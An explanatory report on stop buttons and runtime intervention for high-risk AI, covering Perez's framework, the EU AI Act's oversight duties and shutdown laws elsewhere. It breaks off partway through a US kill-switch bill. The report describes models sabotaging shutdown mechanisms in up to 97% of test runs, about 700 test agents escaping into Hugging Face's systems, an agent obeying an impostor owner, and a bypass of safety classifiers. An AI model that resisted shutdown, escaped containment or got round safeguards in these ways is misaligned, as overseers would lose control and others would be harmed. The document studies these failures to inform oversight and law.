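# Runtime intervention in high-risk AI systems and how to verify that it works

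## What it means to intervene in an AI system while it runs

Runtime intervention is any action that changes, blocks or ends what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is doing while it is in use. Examples range from a loan officer setting aside one credit score to a company cutting off every user of a model overnight. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act (Article 14), require companies to make intervention possible where a system's errors could harm people's health, safety or rights. Whether a stop button, kill switch or emergency shutdown prevents harm depends partly on who is watching, whether they feel entitled to act, and what happens to the system after it halts.

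An accident with a much simpler machine shows the difference. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts that riders went past McCluskey for more than twenty minutes and that none pressed the marked stop button beside them, though two pulled at him briefly before moving on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past and that the first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

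When an escalator at Davis Square station trapped a rider, stopping it took more than twenty minutes, although it had a labelled stop button that nobody needed permission to press. The transit authority told the public afterwards that anyone may stop an escalator in an emergency, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, and ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. WHDH's *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026) reported that it was the person just ahead and that the rider's hand was injured. A single case cannot show that the campaign made the difference. At Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, a station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider fell, according to *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026)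 from WMSC, the commission that oversees safety on the city's metro. The stop devices were much the same, so an inspector who looked only at the hardware could not have predicted how long each stop would take.

### From overriding one output to withdrawing the system

Interventions differ in how much of a system they affect and for how long. The mildest is an override, in which a person disregards, replaces or reverses one output and the system carries on as before. A person or software can also block an action, which prevents it from taking effect. A pause suspends all activity but preserves the system's state so that it can resume where it left off. In a fallback, the system keeps working with reduced powers, or something simpler takes over. A halt ends the running activity, and the system must then start afresh. Withdrawal takes the system out of service, often everywhere at once, until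 someone decides it may return.

The table gives invented examples for a system that scores loan applications, a fleet of warehouse robots, and an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as email or a file system.

| Intervention | Loan scoring | Warehouse robots | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | An officer grants a loan that the model advised against | An operator sends a robot down a different aisle | A manager discards the agent's draft and writes her own |
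| Block one action | Staff hold back one rejection letter | A limiter rejects one command to exceed walking pace | A filter refuses one request to delete a folder |
| Pause | New applications wait in a queue | Robots stand still, powered and ready | The agent keeps its task but takes no further step |
| Fall back | A fixed points table replaces the model | Robots continue at crawling speed | The agent may read files but not change them |
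| Halt | The scoring service shuts down and staff decide every case | Brakes engage and the motors lose power | An operator ends the process and revokes its passwords |
| Withdraw | The bank removes the model from all branches | The owner takes the fleet out of use pending repairs | The developer closes access for all customers |

An agent's actions can be blocked because a separate program carries them out. A model asked to send an email produces only a request, as Perez points out, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the account acts on that request. That program is conventional software, so its owner can revoke a password or cut a connection whatever the model produces.

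The rows are ordered by scope, but a wider intervention is not always safer. Pausing a system that processes loan applications does little harm, but a driverless car that stops in a motorway lane could kill someone. Official names are also an unreliable guide to how strong an intervention is. When the US road safety regulator "recalled" two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in December 2023, the cars all stayed on the road and received a software update that added alerts and restrictions. California fully withdrew the driverless taxi company Cruise's permission to operate when it suspended the company's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

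In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic used both a fallback and a withdrawal. It released its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that sort incoming requests, which diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

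### The chain from detection to restart

Every intervention depends on a sequence of steps. Someone or something must *detect* that the system is going wrong. A person or a preset rule must *decide* to act, and a *command* must reach the right part of the system. The system must then *halt* or, in a milder intervention, change course. After that it must *hold* in a safe state, in which neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it causes unacceptable harm. Finally, someone must decide whether the system may *restart*, and on what terms.

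The cases that Perez collects show that the links fail in very different ways. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room, but operators attributed the high pressure to a familiar condensate problem, and a release of methyl mercaptan killed four workers. At Davis station, anyone could see the danger, but no one decided to intervene. Trained people also hesitate, and only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. A command can also come from the wrong person. One AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The halt itself has limits too. No rule can shorten a train's braking distance, and an agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

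The need to keep a system in its safe state is easy to overlook, because a stopped machine looks safe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their air pressure. When that locomotive caught fire during the night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

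Restarting can take far longer than stopping. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of its second crash, and set no date for its return. The aircraft returned only after new software, new pilot training and a new certification. A November 2020 directive listed what each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

Verifying a runtime intervention means showing that each link works and that the links work together. Testing each link separately does not show that they work together. At Lac-Mégantic, the firefighters followed their instructions, and in doing so removed what was keeping the train in place. A chain can also be much less reliable than its individual links. If each of the five links from detection to safe state works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).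 In practice, links are seldom independent. For example, a network failure that prevents people from monitoring a system may also block their stop command.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez, who holds that stopping is a legal and institutional practice more than a device, puts four questions to any stop mechanism.

- What can be stopped, at which point, how quickly, and with what collateral harm? He calls this the matter of *technical affordances*.
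- Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection? This is *interruption authority*.
- What evidence or signal is enough to justify stopping? These are the *epistemic triggers*, "epistemic" meaning to do with knowledge.
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop? This is *epistemic standing*.

The Anthropic episode shows why the first question does not settle the others. The company clearly could cut off access. The government justified its order by citing a demonstrated way round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The dispute over evidence reflected another, over whether the company or the state should have the final say on the model's safety. Access returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier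 that blocked the bypass.

An assessor can use the four questions to identify a badly designed arrangement, but not to predict whether people will act within a well-designed one. At Davis station, all four had good answers: the button worked on the spot, anyone could press it, the emergency was in plain view and recognising it took no expertise. Perez does, however, list the available but unused stop among six ways in which stopping fails.

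### Four types of stopping problem

Perez also sorts stopping problems into four types and names a typical machine for each. The *escalator* is the base case, in which the hazard is visible and stopping is generally safe. Stopping it still involves a tradeoff, because an abrupt emergency stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority at first did not advertise its stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

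Stopping a *process plant* can itself be dangerous. A refinery holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in mid-reaction, and a sudden loss of power can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". As a result, the worker who sees the danger may not have the authority to act on it. California's refinery rule partly addresses this by allowing any employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one.

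Stopping a train also requires coordination, because a stopped train becomes an obstacle to the train behind. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail as a warning. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers this.

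*AI agents* raise all of these difficulties and two more. The first is that control is divided. The developer, the company using the agent and the operator of the servers can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it did not know whose agents they were and could not shut them down at the source. OpenAI, which controlled the source, had not noticed the intrusion and traced the agents to its own test only days later.

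The second addition is resistance, since a capable agent can model the stop mechanism and find a way around it. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Perez acknowledges that these tests are stylised and that nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the comparable rate was roughly 16%. These results are enough to rule out a stop that depends on the agent's cooperation, but they do not show that resistance is the most likely cause of failure.

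Real systems mix the types, and some fit none of them well. A hiring or credit model, for example, is easy to switch off. The difficulty is almost entirely in getting evidence that it has rejected someone wrongly, because a wrongly rejected applicant looks like any other rejected applicant.

### Approving every decision and supervising from outside

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles a person can have in a running system by what happens if the person does nothing. In the first, commonly called "human in the loop", the person must approve every decision, and the system produces none without that approval. In the second, commonly called "human on the loop", the system produces decisions by default, and a supervisor can prevent, change or override them. A computer that acts once a person agrees may look nearly the same on a screen as one that acts unless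 a person objects within ten seconds. But if the person has fallen asleep, the first computer waits, while the second acts when the ten seconds are up.

The same person may have to approve some of a system's actions and object to others. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can control the braking only beforehand, by setting the distance or sensitivity at which it triggers.

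An approval step lets nothing through without a human act, but it reduces no risk if the person clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word *overseer* for someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. They assign this role to the person with the switch. This is a proposal about concepts, not a reading of the AI Act, and one may object that an attentive approver who rejects bad decisions also protects people. Even so, a signature on every decision shows only that someone was present, and an assessor needs to know what that person would have caught.

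The overseer must also be independent of what they oversee. A judge who weighs a risk score against her own knowledge of the case can notice when the score is wrong. A clinician who has worked for years with an intensive-care warning system may have learned to see danger through its predictions, and then has less to check them against. Anyone who both operates and oversees a process risks the same problem. Where no second person is available on the spot, Baum and Laux suggest that somebody elsewhere in the organisation review the overall pattern of decisions.

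The overseer often works for a different organisation from the one that built the system, and the law divides the duties between the two. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a *provider* as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a hospital buys a warning system for its intensive-care unit, the manufacturer is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the clinician assigned to watch the alerts is the overseer. The manufacturer must build in a way to halt the system, and the hospital must ensure that someone oversees it, largely by following the manufacturer's instructions. Perez observes that neither duty establishes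 who may order a halt or on what evidence, so the two organisations have to decide this themselves before the clinician needs to know.

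## Finding out which laws require a stop or an override

Whether a company must provide a stop or an override depends on what its AI system does, where people use it and when it came onto the market. The EU AI Act sets the most detailed duties, mainly for private companies. South Korea, Vietnam and China give public authorities more direct powers to order a halt. The United States has no general duty to provide a stop or an override, and its states mostly require companies to report incidents and disclose information.

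### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The AI Act's duties on overriding and stopping apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Under one, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for use in one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment, creditworthiness and the administration of justice. A bank's loan-scoring model would normally qualify this way.

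The other route is through product safety law. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the two conditions in Article 6(1). The system must be a product covered by the EU legislation in Annex I, or a safety component of one. That legislation must also require an outside body to check, before sale, that the product meets its legal requirements (a conformity assessment).

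In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under its recitals, a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count, so a program that stops a warehouse robot before it hits someone would qualify, but one that only finds the robot a faster route would not.

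The same amendment removed machinery, including many robots, from the AI Act's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on design, testing and human oversight, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules to be reflected do not include Article 26, which requires deployers to suspend a dangerous system, so a warehouse owner would have to look for that duty in machinery or workplace law.

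A provider whose system falls under Annex III can still argue, under Article 6(3), that the system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a human reviewer stays in the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026.

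### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed them because the technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. Older guides can give outdated dates, and Hannes Snellman's copy still shows the 2027 date for products. In October 2026, the Commission's online edition was still the text consolidated on 27 July, with no later change to these dates.

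Whether the high-risk duties apply depends on when a system enters service as well as on its purpose. If a private bank puts a scoring model into service in November 2027, the duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after 2 December. An identical model that enters service a month later must comply from the start. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

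The Commission may also limit particular AI Act requirements, without a new act of parliament, for products whose sector law already gives equivalent protection. A medical device manufacturer, for example, should check for such a decision before designing its oversight measures around the AI Act alone.

### What the provider must build

The core duty is in Article 14. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. They must understand the system well enough to notice anomalies, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to intervene in two ways:

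- Under point (d), they can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Under point (e), they can intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A loan officer who can reject any score may still have no means of preventing the model from scoring the next thousand applicants.

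Article 14(3) lets the provider build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in an on-screen stop button, or specify that the hospital must have a trained nurse present while the system runs. The provider must identify each measure before the system goes on sale, and the measures together must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

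Perez quotes Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, as calling for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The article does not mention such constraints. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own. Even so, a provider would have difficulty reconciling Recital 73 with a stop function that depends on the system's cooperation.

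Providers must enable the capabilities in paragraph 4 "as appropriate and proportionate", which allows them to fit each measure to the system. Closing the program may be enough to halt a tool that ranks job applicants once a month, but a system that helps run an electricity grid may need a planned shutdown sequence and something to take over.

A provider might go further and argue that its system needs no stop function at all. The wording gives that argument some support, because the phrase qualifies all the capabilities in paragraph 4. But paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it contains no such qualification. Courts have not yet settled how far the qualification goes, because the duties do not yet apply. A provider that leaves out the stop function should at least record why overriding single outputs would be enough to prevent the harm.

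Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these people are approvers.

This rule's protection depends largely on the checkers working separately. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one false match in a hundred, but if the second checker copies the first, the rate stays at one in ten. EU or national law may waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have especially serious consequences.

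### What the provider must document and test

Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. The instructions for use must describe those measures to the deployer, as the European Commission's *Article 13* page shows. The instructions must also state what maintenance the system needs and how often. This maintenance schedule is a natural place to say when the deployer should test the stop function.

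Perez considers these provisions weak. Both take effect before anyone uses the system, and they single out only the technical measures that help people interpret its output. A provider could therefore describe its dashboard at length and its stop function in one line. The documents still have some force, because if the technical documentation is missing and the provider does not correct this, the national authority must restrict, prohibit or recall the system.

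Article 9(6) to (8) sets out the testing duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing must show that a system performs consistently and meets the requirements in the same section of the Act. That section includes Article 14, so providers must test the means of intervention as well as the accuracy of the output.

Providers must carry out these tests before the system goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They therefore have to set the pass mark before seeing the results. The Act leaves the figure to the provider, who might, for example, require a halt command to take effect within two seconds in at least 99.9% of trials. The Act also sets no timetable for repeating the tests after sale, but the provider must keep the wider risk management process running and review it regularly throughout the system's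 life.

### What the deployer must do

Once a system is in use, the duties in Article 26 apply to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must ensure that its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that trains a nurse to recognise a failing system but requires a manager's signature before she may switch it off has given her competence but not much authority. The deployer may otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

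Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of a system when the deployer has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If nurses notice that a warning system overlooks patients on a new drug, the hospital does not have to wait until someone is harmed or the manufacturer agrees before suspending use.

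The wording refers to risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions, and does not expressly cover risks from departing from them. It requires the deployer to inform others "without undue delay" but sets no separate time limit for suspension. Banks and other financial institutions meet the duty to monitor by following their own sector's governance rules, but this exception mentions only monitoring, so on its face it does not release them from the duty to suspend.

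A provider that believes its system breaks the Act must also take action, and its options under Article 20 include disabling or recalling the system. Public authorities have no access to the stop button. They can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within a set period of up to 15 working days, and can take their own measures if it fails. Perez points out that "recall" includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use, and that these powers cover a system that is already running only because of this definition.

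### What the Act leaves open

The AI Act does not specify how quickly a stop must take effect. A halt that takes ten minutes could satisfy the wording of Article 14(4)(e), although it would be useless on a machine that can injure someone in half a second. A provider has to set a time limit based on the hazard and justify it under the general requirement that oversight be effective.

The Act requires the system to stop in a "safe state", but Perez found no definition of that term in the Act or the other instruments he surveyed. He also found no rule on the order in which to shut down a system's parts. For a loan scorer, the safe state might be a queue that staff can work through by hand, while for an AI agent it depends on which parts have stopped and which actions the agent has already started.

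The Act also leaves the evidence needed for a halt largely undefined. "Reason to consider" is a low bar for the deployer, but it is unclear whether one bad output, a pattern of complaints or a warning from another customer is enough. No provision requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped, or specifies what must change before use can resume or who decides. Perez describes the relations among provider, deployer and authority as a chain of notifications, in which the Act fixes the order in which the parties are told but not the order in which they act.

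The Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which include the oversight, testing and suspension duties. These guidelines may narrow some of these gaps. Until they exist, it is up to the provider and deployer to agree on triggers, stopping times and restart conditions.

### Orders to halt in South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's government has an emergency power that the EU lacks. Under Article 60 of the 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or service provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

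However, the law does not require anyone to have a shutdown function ready. The science minister may publish minimum protective measures that include one, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company could therefore receive a binding request to activate a shutdown function it was never required to build, and might cite this as its good cause. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body to exercise it, could work in an emergency.

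South Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026, still does not require an emergency shutdown. The Act mentions shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. It does require companies to manage risks and to assign human oversight to high-impact AI. If the science minister investigates and finds that a company has broken these rules, the minister can order it to end or correct the violation. Such an order could take a service offline, but it responds to a breach of the law and would be too slow to deal with a fault in progress.

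Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. The competent state agency can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can have them suspended or shut down if it decides they pose a risk of serious harm.

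China's rules target services and content. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the cause. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct the problem or if the circumstances are serious. Measures on human-like interactive AI, in force since 15 July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the records. Regulators may require the provider to suspend related services, and can order it to stop providing them if it refuses to comply.

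Suppose a high-risk AI system in a hospital starts giving advice that could kill a patient tonight. In the EU, the overseer can interrupt the system and the hospital must suspend its use, but no official can order an immediate halt under the AI Act. In South Korea, an agency head could immediately request a shutdown. In Vietnam, the authority's Article 12 power depends on a serious incident, so a danger that has not yet caused harm might not trigger it. China's two measures would not clearly apply, because the advice is not illegal content and, in most hospitals, the system is not a human-like companion.

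### How common binding stop requirements are

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU AI Act, both Korean Acts, Vietnam's law, the two Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU AI Act, Korea's Informatization Act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four require stopping a service or someone's use of it.

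Perez counts a provision if it lets someone order the interruption of an AI system or a service, or requires someone to carry out such an interruption or make it possible. An order to end a legal violation also counts if obeying it might require the company to stop providing the system. Korea's newer Act qualifies on this basis. He leaves out measures that cut off a single user, duties to report or disclose, and general enforcement powers.

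He also excludes whole bodies of law that govern activities where AI is now used, such as vehicle codes and employment discrimination law, so the survey is incomplete as a checklist. Texas, for example, requires the responsible state department to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation when the vehicle is unsafe to operate. A robotaxi company that consulted only the AI statutes would miss this rule, which is the one most likely to stop its cars from operating.

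Seven in forty is therefore a rough figure. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one entry gives seven in 28. The list also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which could not impose a legal duty to stop or override a system. However, one of the seven concerns missing content labels and has little to do with dangerous systems. The lack of detail is a more robust finding, since none of the instruments specifies the order of steps for a halt and almost none covers what must be preserved.

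Many countries would add no laws to the count. According to Perez, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Singapore, Switzerland and Mexico still had no binding AI statute in July 2026. Japan has one, but it does not give anyone the power to halt a system.

### United States rules for agencies, weapons and private companies

No federal law in the United States gives a public authority a general power to halt an AI system, although members of Congress have proposed one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system. Two executive documents come closer, but they govern the government's own actions.

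Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. It applies to "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure human oversight and intervention suited to the use. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. A benefits agency could meet this requirement without a stop button by sending doubtful cases to its staff.

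Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets a kind of concrete trigger that the AI Act lacks. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. The government can replace either document without a vote in Congress, and neither is among Perez's forty instruments, so anyone relying on one should confirm which version is in force.

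State laws mostly impose duties other than a stop or an override. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act contains the same wording. Perez points out that neither law gives anyone authority to interrupt the model during or after the incident. A developer could report on time and leave the model running without breaching the reporting duty.

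Twelve states have passed laws requiring operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. None requires the operator to end the conversation. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring a stop. A company that licenses out its generative AI must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. That customer must then stop using the system, but other customers can continue to use it.

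### Whether Article 14 can work for AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's approach to oversight suits AI agents badly, because companies build agents to work largely without people. They say the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between known parties. In their view, these assumptions fit agents less well.

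In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine for a month. It found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. The shop lost money through many small decisions, few of which would have looked alarming on their own. A right to override individual outputs is of little help against this kind of cumulative failure.

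Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, answers part of this objection by reading Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override, but not that a person be present. On this reading, the provider of an agent can choose how to meet the requirement, for example with spending limits, a delay before irreversible actions, or a monitor that pauses the agent and calls a person when losses mount. If no combination of measures gives people effective control, the provider is not allowed to sell the agent for a high-risk use.

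The reply is a persuasive reading of the text, but a required result is of little use if nobody can check it. Bauer concedes that regulators can mostly observe only procedure, such as whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, and calls this a poor proxy for real capability. He cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and over-reliance on AI caused 45.5% of the errors they made with its assistance. His pessimism is more justified for human vigilance than for the stop function, because an assessor can send an agent a halt command, time the response and look for activity that continues elsewhere.

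The more serious difficulty may be the earlier step of classification. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applications falls under Annex III, but a general office assistant with access to email, files and payments may not. If it does not, Article 14 does not apply to it, however much damage it could do. EU lawmakers do expect some agents to fall under the high-risk rules, since the July amendment added "Agentic AI" to the categories of technology that outside assessors can apply to examine.

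Dividing responsibility is also harder for agents. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. The firm that trained the underlying model, and still runs it, must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, but no longer has the provider's duties. Perez warns that this can shift the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system. A company that builds a product on someone else's model should therefore obtain a contractual right to a prompt halt.

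### Duties, duty-holders and dates

The table covers the main duties and powers. For the EU, "both dates" means 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

| Law | Duty or power | Who holds it | What it applies to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 14(4) | Enable override and stop, as appropriate and proportionate | Provider | High-risk system | Both dates |
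| EU AI Act, Art. 14(5) | Have two people confirm each match before acting | Deployer, through measures the provider identifies | Remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Art. 13(3)(d) and Annex IV | Document the oversight measures | Provider | High-risk system | Both dates |
| EU AI Act, Art. 9(6)–(8) | Test against thresholds set in advance | Provider | High-risk system | Both dates |
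| EU AI Act, Art. 26(2) | Assign competent overseers with authority | Deployer | High-risk system | Both dates |
| EU AI Act, Art. 26(5) | Suspend use and inform others of a risk | Deployer | Its own use of the system | Both dates |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Meet requirements that the Commission has yet to write | Mainly the manufacturer | High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |
| South Korea, Informatization Act, Art. 60(3) | Request an emergency shutdown | Head of a central agency; the recipient must comply absent good cause | System or service | In force since 2020 |
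| South Korea, AI Framework Act, Art. 40(3) | Order a company to cease or correct a violation | Science minister | Provision of the system | 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam, AI Law, Art. 12 | Fix, suspend or recall after a serious incident | Developer and provider; the state agency can require suspension or recall | AI system | 1 March 2026, with 12 or 18 months for existing systems |
| China, generative AI measures | Stop illegal content; suspend the service on order | Provider; regulator gives the order | Content or service | 15 August 2023 |
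| China, human-like AI measures | Limit or stop the service on a major security threat | Provider; regulator can also order a stop | Service | 15 July 2026 |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Provider | One customer's use | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents; no duty to stop | Developer of the most capable models | Incident | Enacted 2025 |
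| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents; no duty to stop | Developer of the most capable models | Incident | 1 January 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Provide intervention and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Federal agency | Its own high-impact AI | Issued April 2025 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Allow human judgment; end engagements that exceed set limits | Department of Defense | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Reissued January 2023 |

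## Emergency shutdown duties proposed for the most capable models

The EU's stop duty depends on what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model may screen job applicants for one customer and write software for another, and a fault in it can affect both. In 2026, some US lawmakers therefore proposed shutdown duties for the most capable models, regardless of how customers use them.

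The main examples cited for these proposals are two events from that summer. In June, an order under export rules led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites both and argues that nothing currently requires developers to keep a working means of intervention. None of the proposals described here had become law by early December 2026.

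### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 and sent it to the governor. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with certain modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself, and its derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions. For the model and its derivatives, the duty applied only to what the developer controlled. A laboratory would have had to stop every copy on its own servers, but not a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running independently. The bill partly filled that gap by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was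 using to train or run models.

Because stopping a model can also do harm, SB 1047 required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The developer would have to make this difficult judgment during an emergency, and might not know which of its customers used the model to run a water plant or a hospital. The developer also had to write down in advance the conditions under which it would shut the model down.

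Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, an argument for regulating how models are used. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he issued an order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

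- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
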